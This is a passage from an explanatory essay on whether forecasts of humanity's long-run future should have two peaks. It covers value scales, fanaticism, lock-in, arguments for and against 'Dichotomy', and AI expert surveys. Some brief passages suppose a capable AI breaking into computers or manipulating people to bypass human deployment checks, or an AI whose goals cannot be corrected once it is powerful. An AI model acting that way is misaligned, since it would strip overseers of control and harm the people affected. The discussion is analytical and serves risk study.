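This matters a great deal for Omar, who has so far treated his whole 30% as extinction. Suppose he scores a middling future at 50 and moves one percentage point of that 30% to the worst feasible future. His average falls from 57.5 to 56.5 if the worst future scores −100, and to about −9,940 if it scores −1,000,000. He needs to separate extinction from the worst feasible future before he can use his forecast to make decisions.

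### Whether the worst is as bad as the best is good

It is much easier to cause a human being terrible pain than rapturous joy, which is one reason to think the worst futures are further from zero than the best ones. Forethought offers an evolutionary explanation for this difference. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, by being killed, but nothing that happens in a few minutes could improve those chances by as much, so natural selection favored more intense pain than joy. Other kinds of beings might have joys as great as the worst suffering, and a future full of them could be as good as the worst future is bad.

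This weakens the argument from human experience, but there is another argument for the asymmetry, based on the number of beings. In what Forethought calls common-sense infernotopia, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Making this hell ten times larger seems to make it many times worse, while making a utopia ten times larger doesn't seem to make it anything like ten times better. If the larger hell is ten times worse, people facing the smaller one should risk it for a chance of a painless end only if that chance is above 90%.

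Someone with a linear view can answer that size should count equally for good and bad futures, and that people just find it hard to care about the millionth happy planet. Defenders of the asymmetry have to explain why the millionth tortured planet is different. They might say that each being on it has a complaint, while nobody suffers if a happy planet never exists. This is a serious answer, but it persuades only people who already think that creating happy lives matters less than preventing miserable ones.

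Forethought expects some future actors to try to produce as much good as possible, and far fewer to try to produce as much harm as possible. That is a reason to give the worst futures a low probability, but not to score them as less bad.

### Ceilings and floors

Value is *bounded* above if there is a ceiling that no future, however large, can exceed. Suppose the ceiling is 100, and each star system as good as common-sense utopia closes 80% of the remaining gap. One such system scores 80, two score 96 and three score 99.2. If value is *unbounded*, more of a good thing always adds to the total, and on a linear view each new system adds as much as the last.

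A low ceiling on value fits most people's intuitions about common-sense utopia, but it has the odd consequence that the value of a new happy planet depends on how many already exist, so ancient societies and distant aliens affect what we should do today. If there are a great many aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a small change. Someone with a bounded view should then act much like someone with a linear one.

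Moorhouse and MacAskill consider applying the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes. The forecaster then has to choose how to combine good and bad, and both of the following methods give results that are hard to accept. The first subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, so a million galaxies of bliss and a million of torment score 0, and adding a single common-sense utopia raises the score to 80. The second limits the good and the bad separately, so 10²² blissful star systems and one hellish one score about 100 − 80 = 20.

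A floor under the bad futures is even harder to defend. Near the floor, adding vast amounts of suffering would barely lower a future's value, so a tiny amount of extra happiness could justify it. Combining a low ceiling with no floor therefore seems natural.

In Forethought's example, a hellish star system scores −100 and harm adds up without limit. If someone turned all 10²² reachable star systems into hells, the future would score −10²⁴. A 1 in 10²² chance of this contributes −100 to the expected value, enough to cancel even a guarantee of the best possible future. If the chance is any higher, humanity's survival has a negative expected value, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things a person could do.

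Forethought presents this as a problem for the low ceiling and isn't advising anyone to act on it. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 10²² from one of 1 in 10²⁵, yet with these numbers, whether survival is good or bad depends on that difference. A person can avoid the conclusion by raising the ceiling, so that enormous good can balance enormous harm, or by refusing to base the judgment on such small probabilities.

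### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Raising the scale's upper limit brings back a similar problem at the top. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for this willingness to give up almost anything for a tiny chance of something vastly more valuable.

The classic example is the St. Petersburg lottery, which *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) works through. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2ⁿ dollars if this takes *n* tosses. There is a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring the prizes by their logarithm, and the average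 of the logarithms is finite for this lottery. But if the prizes grow fast enough, that average is infinite too.

A ceiling on value rules out every such lottery. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects that it also changes our values in ordinary finite cases. An example is the choice between one happy star system for certain and a 50% chance of three. Under the ceiling described above, the certain option has a value of 80 and the gamble has an expected value of 49.6. On a linear view, the gamble is better because it yields 1.5 happy systems on average instead of 1. It seems strange to settle this choice by appealing to a paradox about infinite lotteries.

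Ord prefers to keep value unbounded and use the *hyperreals*, a number system with infinite numbers of different sizes. A St. Petersburg lottery with doubled prizes can then be worth more than the original, instead of both being worth "infinity". This makes infinite lotteries easier to compare, but it doesn't reduce fanaticism, since every infinite number is still larger than every finite one.

A blunter response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The threshold would be arbitrary, and a person could justify ignoring almost any danger by dividing it into scenarios that are each too unlikely to count.

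### When the average does not exist

A forecast may have no average if both enormous gains and enormous losses are possible. Suppose civilization has a 1/2 chance of ending at size 2, a 1/4 chance of ending at size 4, a 1/8 chance of ending at size 8 and so on. Whatever its size, life in it is equally likely to be good or bad. Its value is plus its size if life is good and minus its size if life is bad.

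A future worth +2 has a 1/4 chance, so it adds 1/2 to the average. A future worth +4 has a 1/8 chance, so it also adds 1/2, as does every larger good future. Every bad future subtracts 1/2. If Omar pairs each good future with the bad one of the same size, the total stays at 0. If he counts two good futures for every bad one, he still gets to all of them eventually, but the total grows without limit. If he counts two bad futures for every good one, it falls without limit. Every possible future has a finite value, but the average depends on the order he adds them in.

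Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, made this problem well known with a coin game whose payoffs one can reorder to get any total. They say decision theory gives no answer about the game. Alan Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations in Order*, argues that it instead gives several conflicting answers.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the real future resembles these games. In his model, life spreads into separate clusters, and the expansion of the universe eventually puts them beyond each other's reach, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and founding a new one is at least as likely as dying out. Life in the clusters may turn out good or bad on average.

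Wilkinson approximates the result with a distribution he calls the Aquila game. The probability density of a value *v* is *a* / (*b* + |*v*|^1.5), where *a* and *b* are positive constants. The average is this density multiplied by *v* and summed over all values. For large *v*, the product shrinks only as fast as 1/√*v*, so the positive values add up to infinity, the negative values add up to minus infinity, and the average is undefined.

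If a forecaster gives the model any probability above zero, their overall forecast has no average either. Someone who judges options only by their averages then can't say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good.

One objection is that the universe may not allow endless growth. Forethought points out that, on the most widely accepted physics, there are only finitely many ways to arrange the matter and energy within reach. The value of the future would then have a maximum and a minimum, and so an average. Wilkinson replies that we don't know that endless growth is impossible, so we shouldn't give it a probability of zero. That is hard to deny, but it means that a scenario someone thinks almost certainly false can still prevent them from calculating an average.

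### Wilkinson's remedy

Wilkinson's solution, Invariant Value Theory, is to trim the same small probability off the best and worst ends of the forecast, average what remains, and repeat this with smaller and smaller cuts. If the averages approach a fixed number, that number is the value of the forecast. To compare two options, Wilkinson lines up their outcomes from worst to best, subtracts one option's outcome from the other's at each point, and trims and averages the differences in the same way.

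In the coin-toss example, equal cuts remove equally large good and bad futures, so the trimmed average is always 0. If Omar can add one unit of value to every outcome by saving lives today, the trimmed average approaches 1, so saving them is better. Choosing either of two identical cereals is equally good, and raising the chance that life in the future is good from 50% to 51% correctly counts as an improvement.

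The method also allows a comparison with extinction, which some rival methods don't. *Relative expectation theory*, which lines up the outcomes without trimming them, gives no answer when one option changes the chance of survival. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers a more cautious rule, under which one option is better only if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some. This rule favors saving lives today, but it permits either option when the choice is between Nover and Hájek's game and a certain 100.

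Wilkinson's remedy breaks Independence, one of the assumptions behind the scale made from gambles, so anyone who adopts it needs another way to measure value. Wilkinson adds up the value of individual lives. He also cites proofs that any theory that handles such cases must give up either Independence or some other very plausible principle.

The equal cuts may also look arbitrary. If Omar cuts half as much probability from the bottom as from the top, the coin-toss future is worth −1/2 instead of 0. Wilkinson replies that only equal cuts always give a symmetric forecast the value at its center. This is a good reason to make equal cuts for anyone who already thinks equal chances of gain and loss should cancel out, but a more cautious person need not accept it.

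The most troubling result arises when good futures are more likely than bad ones. If the coin comes up good 60% of the time, each size of civilization adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the average, and the total grows without limit as the cuts shrink. Raising the chance from 60% to 60.001% is then worth more than saving any finite number of people today. Wilkinson accepts this and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value implies it. People who find it unacceptable can limit how much the largest outcomes count, for example by using the square root of their size, but they must then give up neutrality about risk. Wilkinson allows that his remedy might also fail in more complicated models of the future, which would give everyone a reason to give up that neutrality.

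## Deciding whether the forecast has two peaks

Once a forecaster has settled on a scale, they can ask whether their probability is concentrated around two values on it. A forecast that combines two stories can still have a single peak, so Omar can't conclude that his has two just because he has one story in which AI goes well and another in which it goes badly.

### How far apart two scenarios must be

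*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) used survey data on Americans in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, but the curve for both together had only one peak. Statistics textbooks often use height as an example of two peaks, on the reasoning that the difference in averages should produce a peak for each sex.

The gap of 5.2 inches is too small to produce two peaks, given a standard deviation of about 2.8 inches within each sex. Combining two normal (bell-shaped) curves with equal weight and the same standard deviation gives two peaks only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart, which is about 5.6 inches here.

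A normal curve bends downward, like the top of a hill, within one standard deviation of its center, and bends upward farther out. If the centers of the two curves are more than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is more than one standard deviation from each center. Both curves bend upward there, so their sum has a dip. If the centers are closer together, both curves bend downward at the halfway point, and their sum peaks there.

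Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to a bad scenario and a good one, and draws a normal curve for each on the scale from 0 to 100:

| Centers | Standard deviation of each | Gap in standard deviations | Peaks | Chance of 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and 65 | 20 | 1.5 | one | 30% |
| 35 and 65 | 10 | 3 | two | 30% |
| 20 and 80 | 10 | 6 | two | 2% |

The middle has the same 30% probability in the first two forecasts, although one has a single peak and the other has two. (About 4% of the first forecast lies outside the scale, which makes no difference here.) The number of peaks therefore doesn't show how likely a middling future is, so someone who thinks one is unlikely has to check the probability of the middle directly.

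The dip is also almost invisible when the gap is just above two standard deviations. At three, the curve is 36% lower at the halfway point than at its peaks. If the odds are unequal, the gap has to be larger for two peaks to appear. Schilling and colleagues put it at about 2.4 standard deviations for a 60–40 split and 2.7 for a 70–30 split.

Small samples and rounding can both produce peaks that mean nothing. A 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height shows two peaks, although all of the students were men. In a class at the University of California at Davis, the men's self-reported heights had a spike at exactly six feet, probably because men an inch or two shorter had rounded up. Someone who builds a forecast by scoring twenty scenarios can easily produce false peaks in the same way, especially if they like round scores such as 0, 50 and 100.

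### Why long-run forecasts can split

Two widely separated peaks are much easier to justify for the distant future than for the next few years. Suppose that in each period, perhaps a decade, civilization has a 10% chance of permanent ruin, a 20% chance of permanent security and a 70% chance of neither. If neither happens, it faces the same odds in the next period.

| After | Ruin | Security | Neither |
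|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 3 periods | 22% | 44% | 34% |
| 5 periods | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| 10 periods | 32% | 65% | 3% |

The chance of still being in neither state after ten periods is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. Security is twice as likely as ruin in every period, so it accounts for two thirds of the remaining probability and ruin for one third.

Someone with these beliefs expects a middling outcome in a decade and a very good or very bad one in a century, and the two forecasts are consistent. If one person says the world will probably muddle through and another says it is heading for one extreme or the other, they may just be talking about different dates.

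The split into two peaks depends on security and ruin both being permanent. Suppose a secure civilization has a 5% chance in each period of falling back into the middle. After ten periods, 11% of the probability is in the middle instead of 3%. After a hundred, the chance of ruin is about 84%, and it keeps rising toward 100%. The forecast eventually has one peak, at ruin, because ruin is the only state that civilization can't leave.

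It is hard to know whether permanent security is possible. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, suggests that a benign body with control over the whole world could provide it, or that settling space could. The essay considers a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival reasonable, which is much lower than the 67% that the example eventually reaches. If the chance of security in each period were 1% instead of 20%, security would be the final state in only 1 case out of 11, or about 9%, and the forecast would have one large peak and a small bump.

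### Lock-in

A civilization can be secure without being good. *Lock-in* means entering a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave, whether the state is wonderful, dreadful or mediocre.

History has many weaker examples of early choices that were hard to undo. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) mentions two that nobody expects to last for a million years: the QWERTY keyboard, which people kept partly because so many had already learned to type on it, and the US Constitution, which could easily have been different and is now difficult to change.

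Forethought describes two ways in which AI could make such choices permanent. In the first, a government could have a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. Unlike human officials, AGI systems could make exact copies of themselves, store backups in many places and reload the original versions to check that their goals hadn't drifted.

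The second is the settlement of space. The distances between stars are enormous, and a defender could surround its system with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wanted. If that makes star systems easy to defend, even a much richer group might never conquer them, and whoever claimed each one first could keep it indefinitely.

Shorter-lived events could also have permanent effects by influencing a later lock-in. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, and then get AGI before those run out. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

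One reason for doubt is that AGI systems would keep learning. Even if their constitution never changed, new evidence could change how they interpreted it, just as courts have reinterpreted old laws. Reloading an original copy of a system would correct this only if the current systems deferred to the copy's interpretation over their own.

If civilization can get locked into a mediocre state, a long-run forecast needn't split into good and bad outcomes. In the example above, suppose the 20% chance of security is split evenly between an excellent society and a mediocre one. After ten periods, ruin, permanent excellence and permanent mediocrity each have a 32% chance. Extending the forecast wouldn't remove the mediocre outcome, because middling futures become less likely over time only if civilization can leave them.

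### Dichotomy

Dichotomy, as Forethought defines it, is a stronger claim than saying that a forecast has two peaks. Under dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either near zero or near some high value, and no action we take could put it anywhere else.

If Dichotomy is true, almost the only way to improve the long-run future is to make the good cluster more likely. Dichotomy therefore supports Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

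MacAskill and Assadi admit that Dichotomy may look implausible from the start. If one person ruled the world forever, for example, the future could be anything from terrible to wonderful, depending on what that person wanted. They still examine three arguments for Dichotomy.

### Whether good societies converge

Perhaps any society above a certain standard eventually finds out what is best and does it, much as a planet's gravity pulls in an object that passes close enough. If so, a society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%, and few civilizations would end up in between.

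The immortal dictator is again a problem for this argument, because the dictator might learn what is morally best and not care. Even if learning what is best were bound to change people's motives, a dictator who liked things as they were could avoid learning it.

A better version of the argument relies on wealth. People's wants for themselves are limited, but they can always do more good. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 1,000 × ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and *y* is the number they spend on doing good. One more dollar for themselves adds about 1,000/*x*, and one more for doing good adds 1. So they spend the first $1,000 on themselves and everything else on doing good. If they cared a thousandth as much about doing good, they would keep the first $1 million, but they would still give away 99.9% of a fortune of $1 billion. Future people may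 be so rich that they would spend nearly all their money on doing good even if they cared about it only slightly.

Forethought replies that some selfish desires have no natural limit either. People may want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies for the sake of collecting them. If many people want to be the richest person alive, they will compete without end, even though nobody needs unlimited wealth to be the richest.

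The larger problem is that people can be wrong about what is good. Someone who spends a galaxy on temples to a favorite god is also acting on a moral preference. One reader of the essay suggested that people who want to do what is right, *whatever that turns out to be*, would pool their evidence and reach similar conclusions. That is plausible, but it doesn't apply to people attached to a particular cause, such as the temple builder. Agreement would also put the peak at whatever future people agreed on, which might not be a very good one.

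### Whether a low ceiling gives two peaks

If value has a low ceiling, as in Nadia's first column, almost any civilization that survives and does reasonably well will come close to it. This supports Dichotomy only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilizations to get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already. If we were, the long-run future would have little more to offer.

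MacAskill and Assadi mainly object that, unless there is also a limit on how bad futures can be, there is no reason to expect all the futures that fall short of the upper limit to have a value near zero. Making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could also be worth more than anything else we could do.

How much this matters depends on how likely those futures are. One reader responded that huge numbers of beings probably won't have lives worse than death if they can end them, except perhaps where someone creates suffering as a threat. But a digital being might not be able to end its own life if someone else controls the computer it runs on. Dichotomy therefore needs both a low ceiling and a reason to think that future beings will be able to end their lives or that nobody will want to trap them.

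### Whether the best uses of resources far exceed the rest

The third argument does not assume a ceiling. Suppose there is a best use of matter and energy, which Forethought calls "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to make, a future without it is worth almost nothing compared with one full of it.

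More exactly, the claim is that uses of resources that are likely to occur and have positive value, excluding those near the top, average less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the very best uses.

Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but it doesn't follow that almost everything future people make will be worthless, because people don't choose arrangements at random. By the same reasoning, General Motors would be very unlikely to produce a working car, since almost no arrangement of matter is one.

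Some better evidence comes from human experience. Dostoevsky wrote that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures. If the bliss lasted five seconds, each second of it would be worth over 60 million times as much as a second of the years given up. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

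Other evidence suggests smaller differences. The sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of sensation. People's choices about gambles also suggest smaller differences. Suppose you could choose between a guaranteed ten years that are always as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neither good nor bad. The gamble would be the right choice if the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as your best moments, but MacAskill and Assadi think the guarantee is better or at least not clearly worse.

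They end up agnostic, which seems right. Humans didn't evolve to feel as much pleasure as possible, so our best moments are weak evidence of what other minds could feel. And if something other than pleasure matters, such as the appreciation of beauty, it's hard to see how anyone could measure the ratio.

### Dividing the universe among groups

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the universe. Suppose people who want to produce valorium hold 30% of the resources, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit of resources. The future then scores 30 + 70 × 0.001 = 30.07. If the first group's share could range from none to all, the score could range from about 0 to 100. Individuals might also split their resources between valorium and themselves.

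Some groups may reach the best kind of society while others never come close to it. This is the first of Forethought's two general objections to Dichotomy, and it also counts against the convergence argument.

However, the shape of the forecast depends heavily on the number of groups. Suppose there are four equal groups, each with an independent 30% chance of producing valorium, and that the others produce almost nothing. The future then has a 24% chance of scoring about 0, a 41% chance of 25, a 26% chance of 50, an 8% chance of 75 and just under a 1% chance of 100. With 10,000 such groups, about 30% will produce valorium, and the score is almost certain to lie between 28 and 32. If extinction is the only other possibility, the forecast has two sharp peaks, at 0 and about 30.

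So dividing resources can bring back the two peaks, as one reader of the essay pointed out. It doesn't bring back Dichotomy, because persuading more of the groups to produce valorium would move the upper peak. The groups' choices probably wouldn't be independent. If most of them rely on AI systems from the same few companies, they may all make the same mistake, which would make the total vary much more.

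### When uncertainty fills the middle

MacAskill and Assadi's second general objection is that nobody knows whether any of these arguments is right. Suppose the middle has a 2% chance under one theory of the future and a 60% chance under another. Someone who thinks the two theories are equally likely should give the middle a 31% chance (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60%). Forethought's *Against Maxipok* compares this to averaging a two-peaked curve with a bell curve, which spreads probability across the middle.

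The forecast might still have two visible peaks, but it no longer fits Dichotomy, which requires the middle to be nearly empty.

MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that this argument is too simple because it assumes that a score of 50 means the same thing under both theories. Suppose the best futures are 1,000 times better if the first theory is true. On a scale where 100 stands for those futures, every future possible under the second theory scores between 0 and 0.1. The second theory's 60% in the middle then moves to the bottom cluster, leaving the middle with only half of the first theory's 2%, or 1%.

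This caveat doesn't apply if two theories share a moral view and disagree only about facts, such as whether societies converge. In that case, 50 means the same on both and the middle does get 31%. If they disagree about morality, the probability of the middle depends on how the forecaster compares value across moral views. MacAskill rejects fixing 0 and 100 across those views, so he can't rely on the 31% in such cases.

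The caveat matters most for valorium. On some methods of comparison, the best futures are far better if valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary uses of resources than if it is ten times better. A forecaster could then let the larger ratio decide the shape of the forecast even while thinking it less likely. Forethought objects that the forecaster should then also consider a ratio of 100,000, and after that ten billion. Unless each step is at least a hundred times less likely than the one before, the most extreme theory always dominates, much as the rarest prizes do in the St. Petersburg lottery. This is a good reason to distrust those methods, but not a reason to think simple averaging is correct.

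### A weaker form of the claim

The full form of Dichotomy is easy to attack because it allows almost no exceptions. One reader of the essay found it implausible and proposed a weaker form, in which *most* of the things that could lock in and predictably keep us from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, even if nobody died.

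The weaker claim allows exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that wastes its half. It is enough to support a forecast with two peaks, and it doesn't require every good civilization to become perfect. But it is a claim about how lock-ins are likely to turn out, so someone who expects many mediocre ones will reject it.

Bostrom's wording is closer to this than to Dichotomy. In an email that Beckstead published with the 2013 essay, he wrote that the idea of existential risk is more useful "to the extent that" likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. He called extinction "quite dichotomous" and mentioned the thought that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. He also allowed that in some scenarios humanity's values and ability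 to coordinate might vary by degrees, and that the value of the future might vary with them.

Beckstead agreed that convergence was a key question. If advanced civilizations can settle into many different states, smaller changes to the future may matter as much as avoiding catastrophe. He thought we could rule this out only if we were highly confident of convergence.

### AI as a normal technology

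Some people's forecasts have a single main peak, where AI changes the world about as much as earlier inventions did. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, have developed this view in the most detail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they object that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) centers on the claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. A more capable model changes the world only through many steps, and people can intervene at each of them. Many of the limits on what AI can do also lie outside the AI system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan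 says these bottlenecks delay the good effects as well as the bad ones, and he expects the changes to take decades.

This would lower the chances of both ruin and security in each period, so more probability would stay in the middle, with neither reached, for longer. If ruin had a 1% chance per decade and security 2%, the chance of neither after ten decades would be 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, compared with 3% in the earlier example.

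Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what happens after that. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers. Their view is therefore a reason to expect one peak in the medium term, but someone could accept it and still think the world will be either very good or very bad in a thousand years.

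Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to apply the view, and *At a glance* lists their essays up to August 2026. One from June argues that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. One from August presents two case studies as early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. An earlier essay argues that AI won't have sudden effects when it reaches any particular level of capability. That claim matters for a forecast with two peaks because many people who expect two peaks also expect a single moment that decides the outcome.

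In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

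The proof counts against anyone who thought AI couldn't do original research, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, because a theorem affects few people until someone uses it. When readers moved toward their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled, since one product shouldn't change anyone's mind that much. The same caution applies to one proof, though Yudkowsky has a partial answer, because people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign and he didn't pick it out afterward.

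Their main disagreement is over whether a sufficiently capable AI would wait to be deployed. If it could break into computers or manipulate people, it might bypass the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI could bypass those steps.

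### A future of compromises

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a short essay by Lovre, starts from a deliberately simplified version of a story common on LessWrong. Someone builds an extremely powerful AI. If researchers have worked out how to align it with human aims, the result is close to utopia, and otherwise everyone dies. In that story, the distribution of the future's value has peaks at about 0% and 100%. Lovre expects the future to look more like the present, with many people and groups reaching compromises.

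Lovre gives four reasons. Progress may be gradual, so that weaker AI systems make the world more resilient before any system could take it over. AI may be superhuman at mathematics or science without being superhuman at everything else. Alignment may be fairly easy, but humanity may not use it to pursue extremely ambitious moral goals. And people may find it easier to trade with AI systems than many writers suppose.

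Most of these reasons are about why catastrophe is unlikely, and on their own they would only make the bad peak smaller. Only the reason about moral ambition lowers the good peak, because a society that could build something close to the best future might settle for less. Lovre's case for a single peak in the middle therefore depends on that reason being right too. The essay sketches the two distributions but gives no probabilities, so it is hard to tell how much each reason matters.

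The Riemann proof fits the second reason quite well, since it shows that AI can be superhuman in one field without showing that it is superhuman in others. But it doesn't reassure anyone who thinks, like Yudkowsky, that AI research will be one of the next fields where AI becomes superhuman.

### One peak at the bottom

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also forecasts one main peak, but at extinction. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's, but they leave the outcome open if governments prevent anyone from building it that way.

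Suppose someone accepts this and thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives in that way. They would then assign nearly all of that 60% to extinction and the other 40% to futures without such an AI. Whether their forecast has a second peak depends on what those futures are like, which the argument about superintelligence doesn't cover.

Yudkowsky's reasons are closer to Dichotomy than this forecast suggests. He has described building such an AI as a pass-or-fail test, because nobody can correct the mistakes of an AI with stable goals once it is powerful enough. In his view, even slightly wrong goals would make the outcome far worse. An AI that passed would work out what humanity would want on reflection and bring it about, so all the successes would be about equally good. On this account, outcomes fall into two clusters with little between them, and the forecast has one main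 peak only because he thinks we are so likely to fail.

A reader could reject his odds and accept the rest of his account. With a 50% chance of passing, the same account gives a forecast very close to all or nothing. But that result depends on a single AI becoming powerful enough to settle everything. If power stays divided among many people and AI systems, as Lovre expects, middling outcomes become plausible again.

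Someone who is unsure whether to believe Narayanan and Kapoor or Yudkowsky and Soares may end up with a two-peaked forecast, even though neither pair expects two peaks. If this person gives half their probability to extinction and half to a long, ordinary future that scores around 50, their forecast has peaks at 0 and 50 and almost nothing near 100. Uncertainty between theories can create peaks as well as fill the space between them, and the peaks it creates needn't be at the extremes.

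### A checklist for two peaks

To claim that the long-run future will be either very good or very bad, with little chance of anything between, a forecaster has to believe all of these things:

- The good and bad futures lie far apart on a scale the forecaster can defend, and their scores vary little within each group.
- There are both good and bad states that civilization almost never leaves, and the forecast looks far enough ahead for it to reach one of them.
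- Few lasting states are mediocre. Good societies improve until they are near the best, or value has a low ceiling and great evils are unlikely, or a single test decides everything.
- No varying share of the universe goes to people who use it badly.
- The forecaster is confident enough in all of this that their doubts don't fill the middle.

The last condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose again that the middle has a 2% chance under one theory and a 60% chance under a rival, both on the same scale. To keep the middle below 10%, a forecaster has to be at least 86% sure of the first theory. Omar gives the middle 25%, which is what he would get if he were about 60% sure of the first theory.

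Whether Omar's own forecast has two peaks depends on how he spreads that 25%. Suppose "extremely bad" means a score from 0 to 10 and "extremely good" means 90 to 100. His 30% and 45% then average 3% and 4.5% per point in those ranges. If he spreads the 25% evenly from 10 to 90, each point there gets about 0.3%, and the forecast clearly has two peaks. If he puts it all between 45 and 55 because he expects a mediocre lock-in, each point there gets 2.5%, and the forecast has three peaks.

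## Reading surveys and combining several people's forecasts

Omar arrived at his 45%, 30% and 25% on his own, and he may want to know what specialists think before acting on them. Several groups of researchers have asked AI experts about very good and very bad outcomes. The answers are easy to misread because a figure that summarizes a group may not match any member's forecast.

### The newest expert forecasts

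The most recent figures come from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists who answer new questions every month. In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimate is 2% if AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

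The next survey, in June and July, was about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The forecast for rapid progress also includes annual economic growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, more than double the recent rate.

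So these experts expect faster progress to raise both the risks and the benefits, as in Omar's tree. But their typical good outcome is far from utopia. They expect life satisfaction to stay nearly flat, with no median in any scenario above 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.44 in 2025.

These medians don't show that any one person expects both extremes, because the experts who fear a catastrophe may not be the ones who expect long lives and fast growth.

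In April and May, the panel also forecast how much AI will change society by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average give a 24% chance that AI will matter as much as agriculture did, and 11% that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. But this scale measures only how big the change is, so a wonderful future and a terrible one could get the same rating. To find out whether the same people expect both, researchers have to ask each person to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes.

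### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey to do this, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", with rapidly growing human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

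Of the respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. That is a weak test, since Lena passes it with her 5% and 1%. Other results are more informative. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones (the net optimists), 48% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, which is about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48). Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome.

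The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the average was 9%. The average was higher because some people gave very large figures.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the averages for all five outcomes from the 2022 round of the survey. The table shows them beside the medians from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues that asked about the same outcomes.

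| Outcome | Average, 2022 | Median, 2019 |
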